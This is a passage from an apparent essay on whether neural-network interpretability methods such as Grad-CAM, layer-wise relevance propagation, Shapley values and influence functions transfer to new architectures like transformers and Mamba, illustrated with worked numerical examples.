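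In a network trained to classify photographs, the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. The reconstructions showed that one map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, although the image patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common.

The method was also useful for design. Zeiler and Fergus applied it to the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge and found that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. They shrank the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and reduced the step size from 4 pixels to 2, which improved classification.

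A month later, Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet was almost the same as a gradient. Backpropagation also runs the flipped filters at a convolution, and it uses the same switches at a pooling layer, because only the largest value in a patch affects the output. The two methods differ only at the rectifiers. Suppose three rectifier units received the inputs (2, −1, 3) on the forward pass, and the signal returning to them is (−1, 2, 4). Backpropagation zeroes the signal where the input was negative and passes down (−1, 0, 4), while the deconvnet zeroes the negative values in the signal itself and passes down (0, 2, 4).

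| Method | Which entries of the signal pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Those where the unit's input was positive | (−1, 0, 4) |
| Deconvnet | Those where the signal itself is positive | (0, 2, 4) |
| Guided backpropagation | Those where both are positive | (0, 0, 4) |

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a study of which parts of a convolutional network are necessary. They replaced max-pooling with convolutions that move in steps of 2. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this lowered the error rate of their best base network from 9.74% to 9.08%, so pooling was optional. But a network without pooling has no switches, and the deconvnet then produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation worked about equally well with and without switches. For this comparison the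 researchers inserted the pooling after training, which may have handicapped the deconvnet, but guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures on a network that had pooling from the start.

This seems to clearly support the second premise, since the method stopped working when its component disappeared, but the deconvnet also had another weakness. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that on a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is chosen. The deconvnet returns noise on the same network, but adding max-pooling makes it behave like guided backpropagation. So the detail in a deconvnet's picture comes largely from the max-pooling switches, which depend on the image, and reveals little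 about the network's decision. When a trained network was given a photograph of a tabby cat, the plain gradient map changed a great deal with the chosen class, while guided backpropagation and the deconvnet gave nearly the same picture for every class.

The plain gradient remained in use and the deconvnet did not, which fits their access requirements. But the gradient was also more informative, so it is unclear from this pair which reason mattered more.

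### Counting saturated gates

An LSTM updates its memory vector c at each step by

c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ g

where f is the forget gate, i is the input gate, g is the new content and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and measured the fraction of the time that each gate spent in each condition.

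Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, so their cells (entries of the memory vector) accumulated information and hardly lost any. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, which would have made its cell ignore the past. Gates in the first layer, unlike those in the other two, were mostly unsaturated. Karpathy and colleagues found this first-layer pattern in all of their models and could not explain it.

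The threshold of 0.9 for right-saturation is generous. The fraction of its value a cell keeps over many steps is the product of its forget gate's values at each step. A forget gate that stays at 0.91 counts as right-saturated, but after 50 characters the cell retains less than 1% of its original value, compared with 95% for a gate that stays at 0.999.

The statistic also depends on how one writes the equations, even for the same architecture. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) repeated the analysis on a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. In its equations, a right-saturated update gate means that a cell keeps its previous value. In the GRU equations that Karpathy and colleagues used, the update gate multiplies the new content, so right saturation means that the cell overwrites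 its value. Anyone comparing update gates across the two papers has to swap the left- and right-saturation figures in one of them.

A standard transformer has no such gates, so there was nothing to count once transformers displaced LSTMs. Gates returned with gated versions of linear attention, a form of attention that takes less compute and summarises the past in a fixed-size matrix. The gated versions multiply the old matrix by a gate before adding new content, much as an LSTM does. Lu, Kobyzev and colleagues (2025) noted in *ReGLA* that people who worked on recurrent networks had long discussed saturation, but nobody had explored it for gated linear attention. Saturation is a concern because the slope of a sigmoid gate with value g is g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at g = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at g = 0.99, so a saturated gate hardly learns.

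Lu and colleagues started the gates at extreme values and compared their distribution before and after training. Ordinary gates tended to stay near the extremes. Gates with a second, "refining" gate, an idea borrowed from work on LSTMs, spread out over many values. Most of these values were well below 1, which they took to suggest that language models tend to favour recent text. Their full model predicted text better than an earlier gated design (a perplexity of 19.0 against 20.8, where lower is better), but they had also changed parts other than the gates.

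Research on LSTM gates also continues. In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) point out that gates must learn useful values before they can protect information over long distances, which the usual account leaves out. Their training signal travels back through the same recurrent steps. In a simplified model whose gates depend only on the current input, that signal is scaled down by the product of all later gate values.

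To test this, they gave networks sequences in which the label depended on two tokens, one at each end. When every training sequence had this form, LSTMs and GRUs fell to 50% accuracy on long sequences, the score of a network that recognises which pair of symbols is in use but guesses whether the two tokens match. When 20% of the training sequences had both tokens within the last ten positions, accuracy on the long-distance sequences stayed at about 90% or higher, and the LSTMs and GRUs matched or beat Mamba and the newer xLSTM.

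### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Some methods moved because researchers found a way to ask less of the network. Class activation mapping (CAM), from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, makes a heat-map of the regions that led a convolutional network to choose a class. It needs a network that ends in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each map to a single number, its average over all positions, and the score for class c is a weighted sum of those numbers. If A(k) is the k-th map and w(k,c) is its weight for class c, the heat-map at position (x, y) is

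M(x, y) = Σ w(k,c) × A(k)(x, y), summed over k

Averaging and summing can be done in either order, so the average of M over all positions equals the class score. The map therefore divides the score exactly among positions.

Most networks of the time ended in fully connected layers, which mix information from all positions in the image. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers from three well-known networks, added global average pooling and trained the networks further on 1.3 million images. Classification accuracy usually dropped by 1 to 2 percentage points. The method located objects with an error of 37.1% on the ImageNet challenge without using location data in training, compared with 46.4% for gradient maps and 34.2% for a network trained on locations.

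Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for rebuilding. Their method gets the importance of each map from gradients:

α(k,c) = average over all positions of ∂y(c)/∂A(k)(x, y)

L(x, y) = ReLU( Σ α(k,c) × A(k)(x, y) ), summed over k

where y(c) is the score for class c. The rectifier keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class.

A small example shows how CAM and Grad-CAM are related. Take a network with global average pooling and two maps of 2 × 2 positions. The first map has a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and its weight is 1. The second has a 2 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, and its weight is −1. CAM gives 4 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right, and the average over the four positions, 0.5, is the class score. Each activation has a weight of a quarter in its map's average, so the gradients used by Grad-CAM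 are 0.25 everywhere in the first map and −0.25 everywhere in the second. The weighted sum is 1 in the top left and −0.5 in the bottom right, and the rectifier turns the −0.5 into 0. The Grad-CAM heat-map is therefore the CAM heat-map scaled by a quarter, without the negative region.

Grad-CAM works without average pooling because it can get the gradients it needs from any differentiable network. Selvaraju and colleagues used it on image captioning and on systems that answer questions about pictures, which CAM could not handle. They also compared the two methods on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network that had to be rebuilt for CAM but not for Grad-CAM.

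| Error on ImageNet validation images (%) | CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the object, one guess | 57.20 | 56.51 |
| Locating the object, five guesses | 45.14 | 46.41 |
| Classifying the image, one guess | 33.40 | 30.38 |

The heat-maps were about equally good, and Grad-CAM users did not have to accept a less accurate classifier. CAM and Grad-CAM are a better matched pair than the deconvnet and the gradient, because they have the same purpose, produce nearly the same heat-maps where both apply, and differ mainly in what they require.

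### What Grad-CAM assumes on a vision transformer

Grad-CAM still assumes that an activation at a given position describes that part of the image. This is fairly safe in convolutional networks, because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood. In a vision transformer, any patch can take in information from any other patch at every layer.

To run Grad-CAM on vision transformers, people discard the class token, which does not correspond to any image patch, arrange the remaining tokens in a grid, and treat each dimension of the token vectors as a map. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of such adaptations, the grid is only for display and does not imply that the transformer represents space internally. The audit also covers choices that the original method does not involve, such as which point in a block to read and whether to merge the attention heads or treat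 them as separate maps. These choices can substantially change the heatmap, so two researchers reporting "Grad-CAM" results for the same transformer may have computed different things.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reports weak results from its adaptation, which treats the outputs of attention blocks as if they were spatially coherent. The reviewers believe the results are weak mostly because tokens are linked more loosely to places in the image and because the method enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the image, but they did not isolate the cause.

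CAM is older than Grad-CAM and requires more of a network's architecture, but it is sometimes easier to apply. Some vision transformers use global average pooling on their patch tokens before the final classification. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) applies the original CAM formula directly to such transformers, with no change to the network and no extra training. This is possible because the formula requires an average followed by a weighted sum, which these transformers provide, and does not require convolutional filters. Like Grad-CAM, CAM still relies on tokens staying close in meaning to their patches.

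### Relevance propagation through products

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and others published in 2015, needed new rules for each family of networks. It divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until every pixel or word has a share. The basic rule is

R(i) = Σ z(i,j) / (Σ z(k,j) over k) × R(j), summed over j

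where R(j) is the share of unit j in the upper layer and z(i,j) is what unit i contributes to j, its activation times the connecting weight. If two units contribute 6 and 2 to a unit whose share is 8, they get 6 and 2. Nothing appears or disappears on the way down, a property known as conservation.

The rule needs a weighted sum to divide, but an LSTM also multiplies activations by gates. One could instead multiply each factor by its gradient, which gives the same result as the basic rule in a simple rectifier network without offsets. But if a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the gate gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the signal gets 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the shares total 4 while the output is 2. If a signal passes through ten gates in a row, the shares add up to eleven times the output.

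In 2017, Arras and others proposed a remedy for LSTMs that gives the signal the whole share and the gate none, since the gate's effect already shows in the size of their product. They later tested this rule on small LSTMs that had learned to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence, a task where the correct shares are known. The rule recovered the numbers' contributions almost exactly, while dividing the share between gate and signal in proportion to their values did badly.

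Transformers also multiply activations, because attention proportions and the vectors they weight both depend on the input. One approach holds the proportions constant, which amounts to the LSTM rule. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) instead splits a product's share equally between its factors and carries it back through the softmax function that produces the proportions. The standard test removes parts of the input in order of estimated importance and measures how quickly the prediction changes. On models including Llama 2 and a vision transformer, AttnLRP's rankings did better than those from plain gradients and from the version that held attention constant.

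Jafari and others published MambaLRP, a version of relevance propagation for Mamba, in the same year. They found that unmodified propagation fails at the activation function, the state-space step and the gate that multiplies two branches of each block. MambaLRP holds the state-space parameters constant and halves the relevance passed through the gate. It restored conservation of relevance and did better than existing methods in removal tests.

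MambaLRP is implemented as ordinary backpropagation with selected quantities held constant, so it needs no more access than a saliency map does. The new work was deciding what to hold constant, which depends on the architecture's operations. Based on access requirements alone, LRP should have been about as portable as gradients, but it was less portable because its rules relied on a structural assumption about sums.

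Architecture families are harder to compare when each needs its own version of a method. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared heat-maps with records of where people looked in pictures of birds, chest X-rays and faces. It used Grad-CAM and two similar methods for convolutional networks, a form of LRP for vision transformers, and MambaLRP for Vision Mamba, a version of Mamba for images. It treated all of these methods as special cases of one function that takes a model, an image and a class and returns a score for every pixel. Vision Mamba's maps matched human gaze well on medical images, but on natural images they had almost no linear correlation with it, despite covering nearly the same area. Because the study used different methods for each architecture, some of this difference may come from the methods rather than from what the networks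 attend to.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced for LSTMs in 2018, handles products differently. The researcher picks a phrase and splits every activation into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else. When a gate multiplies a signal, the method multiplies their parts separately. Suppose a gate is 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from the phrase, and the signal is 3, of which 2 comes from the phrase. The product is 1.5, and the phrase's part is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The method assigns the remaining 1.1, including the terms that mix the two sources, to everything else. Sigmoid functions need a further step that approximates each as a sum of contributions.

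The method scored phrases as well as words. In a review containing "used to be my favorite", for example, it scored "favorite" as positive on its own, although the phrase as a whole is negative.

Splitting every activation in two also works outside LSTMs, but the original splitting rules are specific to them, so researchers wrote new ones for convolutional networks in 2019 and for transformers by 2024. Users of the transformer version trace the influence of an attention head, instead of a phrase, through the network to find which heads work together on a task. On standard tests this took seconds, while earlier automated searches took hours.

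### Attention maps for a model without attention

Attention was first added to recurrent networks for translation, and transformers kept it while dropping the recurrence, so researchers could keep using attention maps, which show the words a model weights most. These maps became very popular after BERT, an influential transformer, appeared in 2018. Barez and colleagues describe the dispute that followed over whether attention is sufficient to explain a model. Critics showed in 2019 that quite different attention patterns could give the same prediction. Others replied that this did not make the patterns the model had learned meaningless.

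Mamba's recurrent step can be rewritten so that it has a map of its own. For each token, the model updates a state h and reads an output y from it:

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t), y(t) = C(t) h(t)

Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly shows that each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs so far. The weight of input j in output i is

M(i, j) = C(i) A(i) A(i−1) ⋯ A(j+1) B(j)

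If B and C are 1 throughout, and A is 0.5 at the second token and 0.8 at the third, the third output weights the three tokens by 0.4, 0.8 and 1. If the model instead sets A to 0 at the third token, the first two tokens no longer affect that output, and the weights become 0, 0 and 1.

Ali and others derived this "hidden attention" in 2024. In *RNN as Linear Transformer*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) write softmax attention, linear attention and Mamba as Y = MX, with only the formula for M differing between them. M has the same role as the attention pattern in a transformer.

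The correspondence is incomplete. The weights in a transformer's pattern add up to 1 for each token, while those in the example add up to 2.2, and weights computed with the formula can also be negative. The formula covers only the state-space step, not the small convolution or the gate in each Mamba block. A transformer head also has one pattern, whereas a Mamba layer has a matrix for every channel, so the researcher must decide how to combine many matrices.

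Even so, the derivation had practical value. In *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) replaced the vision transformer with Vision Mamba in a tool that judges how well two proteins fit together. Vision Mamba was more accurate, raising one standard score on the hardest data set from 64.8 to 68.8 out of 100. Users of the original tool could inspect its attention maps, and hidden attention made it possible to keep such maps, averaged over all heads and layers. Re-derivation can therefore remove a reason not to change architecture. The result does not establish that the maps are faithful, however, and the dispute over transformers' attention maps applies to Mamba's as well.

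### Single units, abandoned and taken up again

Some of the earliest work on modern networks examined units one at a time. Karpathy and colleagues found an LSTM cell that counted the characters in a line, with an activation that started high and fell until the line ended. They also found cells that switched on inside quotation marks or brackets. One of these tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, although training had passed gradients back over only 100. The researchers suggested that the cell had learned on shorter quotations and then generalised.

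Before they developed CAM, some of its inventors had also found that units in convolutional networks act as detectors for objects that nobody had labelled. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and others published in 2017, turned such observations into a measurement:

1. Run a large set of images through the network. People have marked in these images which pixels show which concept, such as "lamp" or "grass".
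2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and mark the regions above it.
3. Divide the number of pixels that the unit's regions share with the concept's regions by the number that either covers.
4. Call the unit a detector for the concept if the result exceeds 0.04.

If a unit's regions cover 300 pixels and the lamps cover 400, with 100 in common, the score is 100/600, or 0.17, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. Bau and others also rotated a layer's activations at random, which left the information in them intact. In these networks, far fewer of the rotated directions matched a concept than the original units had.

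This approach seemed unworkable for language models, because many of their units respond to several unrelated things and the individual entries of the residual stream have no special status. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

Arora and others reopened the question in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning by studying the units in the middle of the feed-forward layers. Unlike the entries of the residual stream, each of these units passes separately through a non-linear function, so rotating them would change what the model computes. They found that explaining a model's behaviour requires about as few of these units as it does autoencoder features. About 100 units were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of units represented intermediate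 steps such as finding the state, and changing those units changed the answer. Unlike autoencoder features, the units are available without extra training.

Unit-level analysis came back because researchers found a better place to apply it, the feed-forward units, within the architecture that had seemed to rule it out. Those units had been there all along, so the method's access requirement cannot explain either the years of neglect or the return. The method is still not portable, since Mamba largely lacks such units.

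### An amended second premise

A method tied to a component stops working where the component is missing, and works again if researchers derive new rules for it or a later design restores the component. Re-derivation accounts for LRP, contextual decomposition and hidden attention. It does not account for CAM, whose formula works unchanged on transformers that average their tokens, for gate-saturation analysis, which resumed when linear attention acquired gates, or for the return of single units. The premise that component-tied methods carry across only if someone re-derives them is less accurate because it leaves out these last three cases.

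Under the amended premise, methods differ in how much work it takes to move them to a new architecture. A probe moved from transformers to Mamba with no new theory, whereas LRP needed a new derivation and new tests for each of LSTMs, transformers and Mamba. Grad-CAM takes less work to move than LRP because its formula stays the same and only the choice of activations has to change, but users have to recheck its assumption about space.

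The work needed to adapt a method to a new network depends on the network's operations as well as on the level of access. LRP and saliency maps both rely on a backward pass, but products of activations broke only LRP's rules. Researchers also need a reason to do the work. They derived relevance rules for Mamba within about a year of its release, but had little reason to rebuild the deconvnet for transformers because a plain gradient was available and more informative.

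## Grounding in general statistics as a rival explanation

TREPAN may owe its portability to decision-tree learning rather than to its modest access requirement. On this rival view, methods that applied an established general theory outlasted those devised for one kind of network.

### Theories older than the networks

Canonical correlation analysis is one of the rival's best cases. The statistician Harold Hotelling published it in 1936 as a way to relate two sets of measurements, such as children's scores on reading tests and on arithmetic tests. It looks for a weighted sum of the first set and a weighted sum of the second that correlate as strongly as possible:

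ρ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all choices of weights a and b

In 2017, Raghu and others used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method earlier applied to test scores, to compare the activations of neural network layers. Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Hampel and others in the 1970s studied how far an estimate moves when one observation gets slightly more weight. Shapley values, now a popular way to divide credit for a prediction among input features, come from a 1953 paper on game theory.

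Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, take the idea further, arguing that an explanation summarises a function the way a mean summarises a dataset. Molnar compares the field to descriptive statistics for models. But Bordt and colleagues' list of such statistics includes Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as well as LIME and Shapley values. A description that fits methods with such different histories can't explain why their histories differ. The rival explanation therefore has to be the narrower claim that a method lasts if its formula comes from a theory that existed independently of neural networks.

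A method with a sound statistical basis can still suit neural networks badly. Suppose we compare two layers on three inputs, and one layer has two units that vary independently. After subtracting the means, some weighted sum of those two units reproduces any pattern across the three inputs, so the canonical correlation is 1 regardless of the other layer's activations. The same thing can happen in practice, because layers often have more units than the researcher has inputs. Kornblith and others pointed this out in 2019 when they proposed CKA. It recognised matching layers of separately trained networks about 99% of the time, compared with about 15% at best for measures based on canonical correlation, although both kinds of measure come from statistics and need only activations.

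The best cases also have modest access requirements, so they fit either explanation. To separate the two, we need methods that share a theory but differ in access requirements, and methods that share access requirements but differ in theory.

### Shapley values with three kinds of access

Shapley's problem was how to share a group's earnings among its members. If v(S) is what a subset S of n players earns, player i's share is

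φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over subsets S without i

A player's Shapley value is the player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could arrive. To explain a prediction, researchers treat features as players and the model's output as the earnings, with absent features set to some baseline value.

Suppose we want to explain the output of a network with one rectifier unit, f = ReLU(9x₁ + 6x₂ − 3x₃ − 3), at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0, 0).

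| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 |
| all three | 9 |

Feature 1 adds 6 when it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders. It adds 9 when it comes after feature 2 alone, 3 when it comes after feature 3 alone, and 9 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is (6 + 6 + 9 + 3 + 9 + 9) / 6 = 7. The same calculation gives 4 for feature 2 and −2 for feature 3, and the three credits add up to the output of 9.

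Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among explanations that assign each feature a credit and add up the credits, only Shapley values have three desirable properties: the credits sum to the prediction, missing features get no credit, and a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination with other features. LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a baseline backwards through a network) all produce explanations of this additive form, but they are not equally portable.

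Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP needs only outputs. Like LIME, it switches features on and off and fits a weighted sum to the results, but the weights come from the theory. A combination with k of n features present gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of combinations of that size. With three features, every combination of one or two features gets a weight of 1/3. If we also require the credits to add up to 9, the best fit is exactly 7, 4 and −2.

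KernelSHAP needs many calls to the model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so in practice it samples some of them, and the results vary from run to run. It also works on language models, with tokens as features and the log probability of a chosen next token as the output. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates that explaining one token this way takes at least a couple of hundred calls. Some commercial interfaces hide the log probabilities, and then the method can detect only changes in the most likely token. SHAP's *Machine Translation Explanations*, a demonstration from the main software library for Shapley values, applies the library to transformers that translate English into Spanish and French.

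DeepSHAP uses the same theory but calculates credit for each small operation in a neural network and passes it backwards through the layers. In the example, moving from the baseline to the input raises the unit's weighted sum by 12, from −3 to 9, but its output by only 9. DeepSHAP therefore multiplies each feature's contribution to the sum by 9/12, which gives 6.75, 4.5 and −2.25. These also add up to 9, but they aren't the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that DeepSHAP is exact for linear and rectifier layers with a single baseline, but this one-unit network is a counterexample. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) correctly describes DeepSHAP as biased. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, whose layer-by-layer rules also violate implementation invariance, according to *A Practical Guide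 Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026).

Common DeepSHAP software relies on a list of nonlinear layers. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, documentation for a genomics library, describes an error caused by a layer missing from that list in BPNet, a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. For one of BPNet's two outputs, the sum of the credits matched the change in the prediction almost exactly. The other output ended in a custom layer that the software treated as linear, and the sums were wrong by between 0.66 and 1.40. The first attempt to add the layer to the list failed because the rule only accepts layers whose input and output have the same size. Once the programmer split the layer in two so that it could be added, the error disappeared.

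TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baselines. It cannot run on a neural network.

| Method | What it needs | What it runs on | Credits in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | outputs | any model | 7, 4, −2 (approximate when it samples) |
| DeepSHAP | a backward rule for every nonlinear layer | deep networks with layers it has rules for | 6.75, 4.5, −2.25 |
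| TreeSHAP | the branches and leaves of a tree | trees and collections of trees | cannot run |

These three methods share a theoretical basis, but their portability depends on what each needs from the model. Other variants that Chen and colleagues review fall between them in portability. One, DASP, estimates Shapley values with less bias than DeepLIFT, but its original version has rules only for linear layers, rectifiers and max-pooling. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) computes Shapley values from attention weights and their gradients. The method is fast and competitive with standard Shapley values, but it cannot be used on a model without attention.

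The access requirements of the three methods don't show which is most useful, though. Chen and colleagues measured how quickly KernelSHAP and other sampling methods converge, using TreeSHAP on tree models to compute the correct values. Tree models remain common for tabular data, so TreeSHAP is still useful even though it isn't portable.

### Influence functions on large language models

Influence functions are easiest to follow for a mean. Suppose ten measurements average 5 and one of them is 14. The formula predicts that deleting it lowers the mean by (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9. The true fall is 1, from 5 to 36/9 = 4. For a model with parameters θ and loss L, the estimated effect of giving training example z slightly more weight on the loss for a test example q is

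I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the weight gradient and H is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on z would lower the loss on q. Nothing here refers to layers, and the formula makes sense for any loss that can be differentiated twice, provided H has an inverse.

H has one row and one column for every parameter, so a model with 52 billion parameters would have an H with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In 2023, Grosse and others nevertheless estimated influence for language models of that size, using an approximation called EK-FAC. In a layer that multiplies its input vector a by a table of weights, the weight gradient for one token is g aᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output gradients vary roughly independently, so it can store one table for each instead of the full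 block of H. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two tables have about 2 million entries in total, while the full block has 10¹². Grosse and others applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers of their transformers.

EK-FAC is therefore a grounded method with a structural assumption. Researchers had to derive separate versions of the underlying approximation for convolutions and recurrent networks, much as they did for relevance propagation. Nearly every architecture, including Mamba, contains layers that multiply by a weight matrix, so the assumption is less restrictive than it seems. A method that depends on a particular kind of layer can still be fairly portable if designers keep using that layer.

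TRAK, which Park and others proposed in 2023, drops the assumption. It takes the gradient of the model's output for each training example separately, compresses it with a random projection, and then treats the network as a simple regression on these compressed gradients. Park and others used it without layer-specific rules on image classifiers, on a model that matches images with captions, and on language models. Averaging over several trained copies of the model improved the results, but training those copies takes considerable computation when the model is large.

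In 2025, Kreer and others removed H altogether. Their Bayesian influence function samples many settings of the weights near the trained ones and records the loss on each example at each setting. If the losses on z and q tend to rise and fall together, more training on z should help with q. The estimate is the negative covariance of the two losses, so it requires only losses and the weight gradients that guide the sampling.

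All three methods estimate much the same quantity but, like the Shapley variants, differ in what they assume about the network. The classical derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, and that the estimate describes the effect of removing an example and retraining. Neither holds for a typical deep network. Bae and others found in 2022 that influence estimates often match retraining poorly but are close to the effect of continuing to train with a changed weight on the example z while penalising movement away from the current weights and predictions. Researchers could apply the formula to deep networks unchanged, but they had to work out again what its output meant.

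### Control theory and state-space models

Control theory is the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft. State-space models use control theory's standard description of a system, in which the matrix A carries the state forward, the matrix B adds the new input and the matrix C reads out the output.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMAMBA*, use a concept from this theory, controllability, to measure how strongly each patch of an image affects a Vision Mamba model. They propose two versions. The Jacobian method adds up the size of a patch's effect on its own output and on every later one:

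score(k) = Σ ‖C(j) A(j) ⋯ A(k+1) B(k)‖, summed over j from k to the end

The terms are the entries of the hidden attention matrix for that patch. This method works for any state-space model. The Gramian method replaces the sum with a closed formula, C² B² / (1 − A²), calculated separately for each entry of the state. It requires A to be diagonal, so that the entries of the state don't mix from one step to the next, as in Mamba and most recent designs.

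A small example shows the shortcut's drawback. Let B and C be 1 throughout, and let A be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 at three successive patches.

| Patch | Jacobian score | Gramian score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 | 1 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.78 |

The Jacobian method ranks the last patch lowest because that patch has no later outputs to affect. The Gramian method ranks it highest because its formula assumes that each patch's A, B and C stay fixed forever, although in Mamba they change at every step.

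Mabrok and Zafari tested only the Jacobian method, on mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells. They reported no timings, so they support the Gramian method's speed only by argument. Their evidence is a set of heat-maps that highlight general texture in early layers and more specific features, such as the border of a lesion, in deeper ones. They did not test whether removing the highlighted patches changes the diagnosis.

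Their first attempt measured how far an input can move the final state, as in classical control theory. The resulting heat-maps were bright only in the corners, where the model's scans of the image begin and end. A patch's effect on the state fades with every step, and the classifier reads the average of all the outputs rather than the final state. To get a useful score, they needed to know a detail of the architecture that control theory doesn't cover.

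Control theory is as general as statistics and predates these models by decades, yet both methods work only on state-space models because both use the matrices A, B and C. The theory itself assumes a system with a state of this form. The Jacobian score could perhaps extend further, because it is a sum of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, which can be computed for any differentiable layer. In that case, the portable part would be the gradient.

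### Methods with little theory behind them

Saliency, the logit lens and steering vectors all ran on newer architectures despite having little theory behind them, which suggests that a method does not need theory to be portable.

Saliency and integrated gradients are a good pair to compare because both need only input gradients. Integrated gradients has a theoretical basis because its formula is the one Aumann and Shapley derived for sharing costs among a continuum of players, as Sarpong and Commey explain. The theory affects what a user may conclude from the results, but not which models the two methods can be run on.

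Grounding may matter more for whether the results are true. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found that gradients don't reliably identify which inputs contributed to a transformer's prediction, and named attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes. Plain saliency has no stated property that would have revealed this problem. Integrated gradients might not avoid it either, because credits can sum to the right total and still be assigned to the wrong inputs.

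The methods fall into four groups:

| | Not tied to a component or model family | Tied to a component or model family |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded in an older theory | KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, canonical correlation, TRAK, Bayesian influence functions | TreeSHAP, DeepSHAP, EK-FAC influence, both X-VMamba methods, Shapley values from attention |
| Little or no older theory | saliency, occlusion, steering vectors, logit lens | deconvnet, guided backpropagation, gate-saturation counts, attention maps |

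Whether or not they had a theory, methods in the left column ran on new architectures, while those in the right column needed new rules or the return of the component they depend on. On this evidence, access and structural assumptions predict where a method runs, and grounding adds almost nothing to the prediction.

The placements of the logit lens and EK-FAC are debatable, since the logit lens needs a residual stream and EK-FAC needs only a kind of layer that nearly every network has. The table also isn't a random sample, because people remember the ungrounded methods that lasted. A fair count would include heuristics from the 1990s and 2010s that needed only outputs or gradients and that nobody now uses. If there are many of those, theory may have helped decide which portable methods people kept.

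### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, which Lau and others introduced in 2023, has a strong theoretical basis and requires little of a network's structure. It measures how complex a trained network is, in the sense of how precisely its weights have to be set. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

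Take a model with a single weight w whose loss is w². The weights with a loss below 0.01 form an interval of width 0.2. If we make the threshold 100 times smaller, the interval becomes 10 times narrower, so its width scales as the threshold to the power 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval becomes only about 3.2 times narrower, a power of 1/4. The power is the learning coefficient λ. In a well-behaved model λ is half the number of parameters, and a smaller value means that the weights have more room to vary without harm. For a real network, researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones:

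λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

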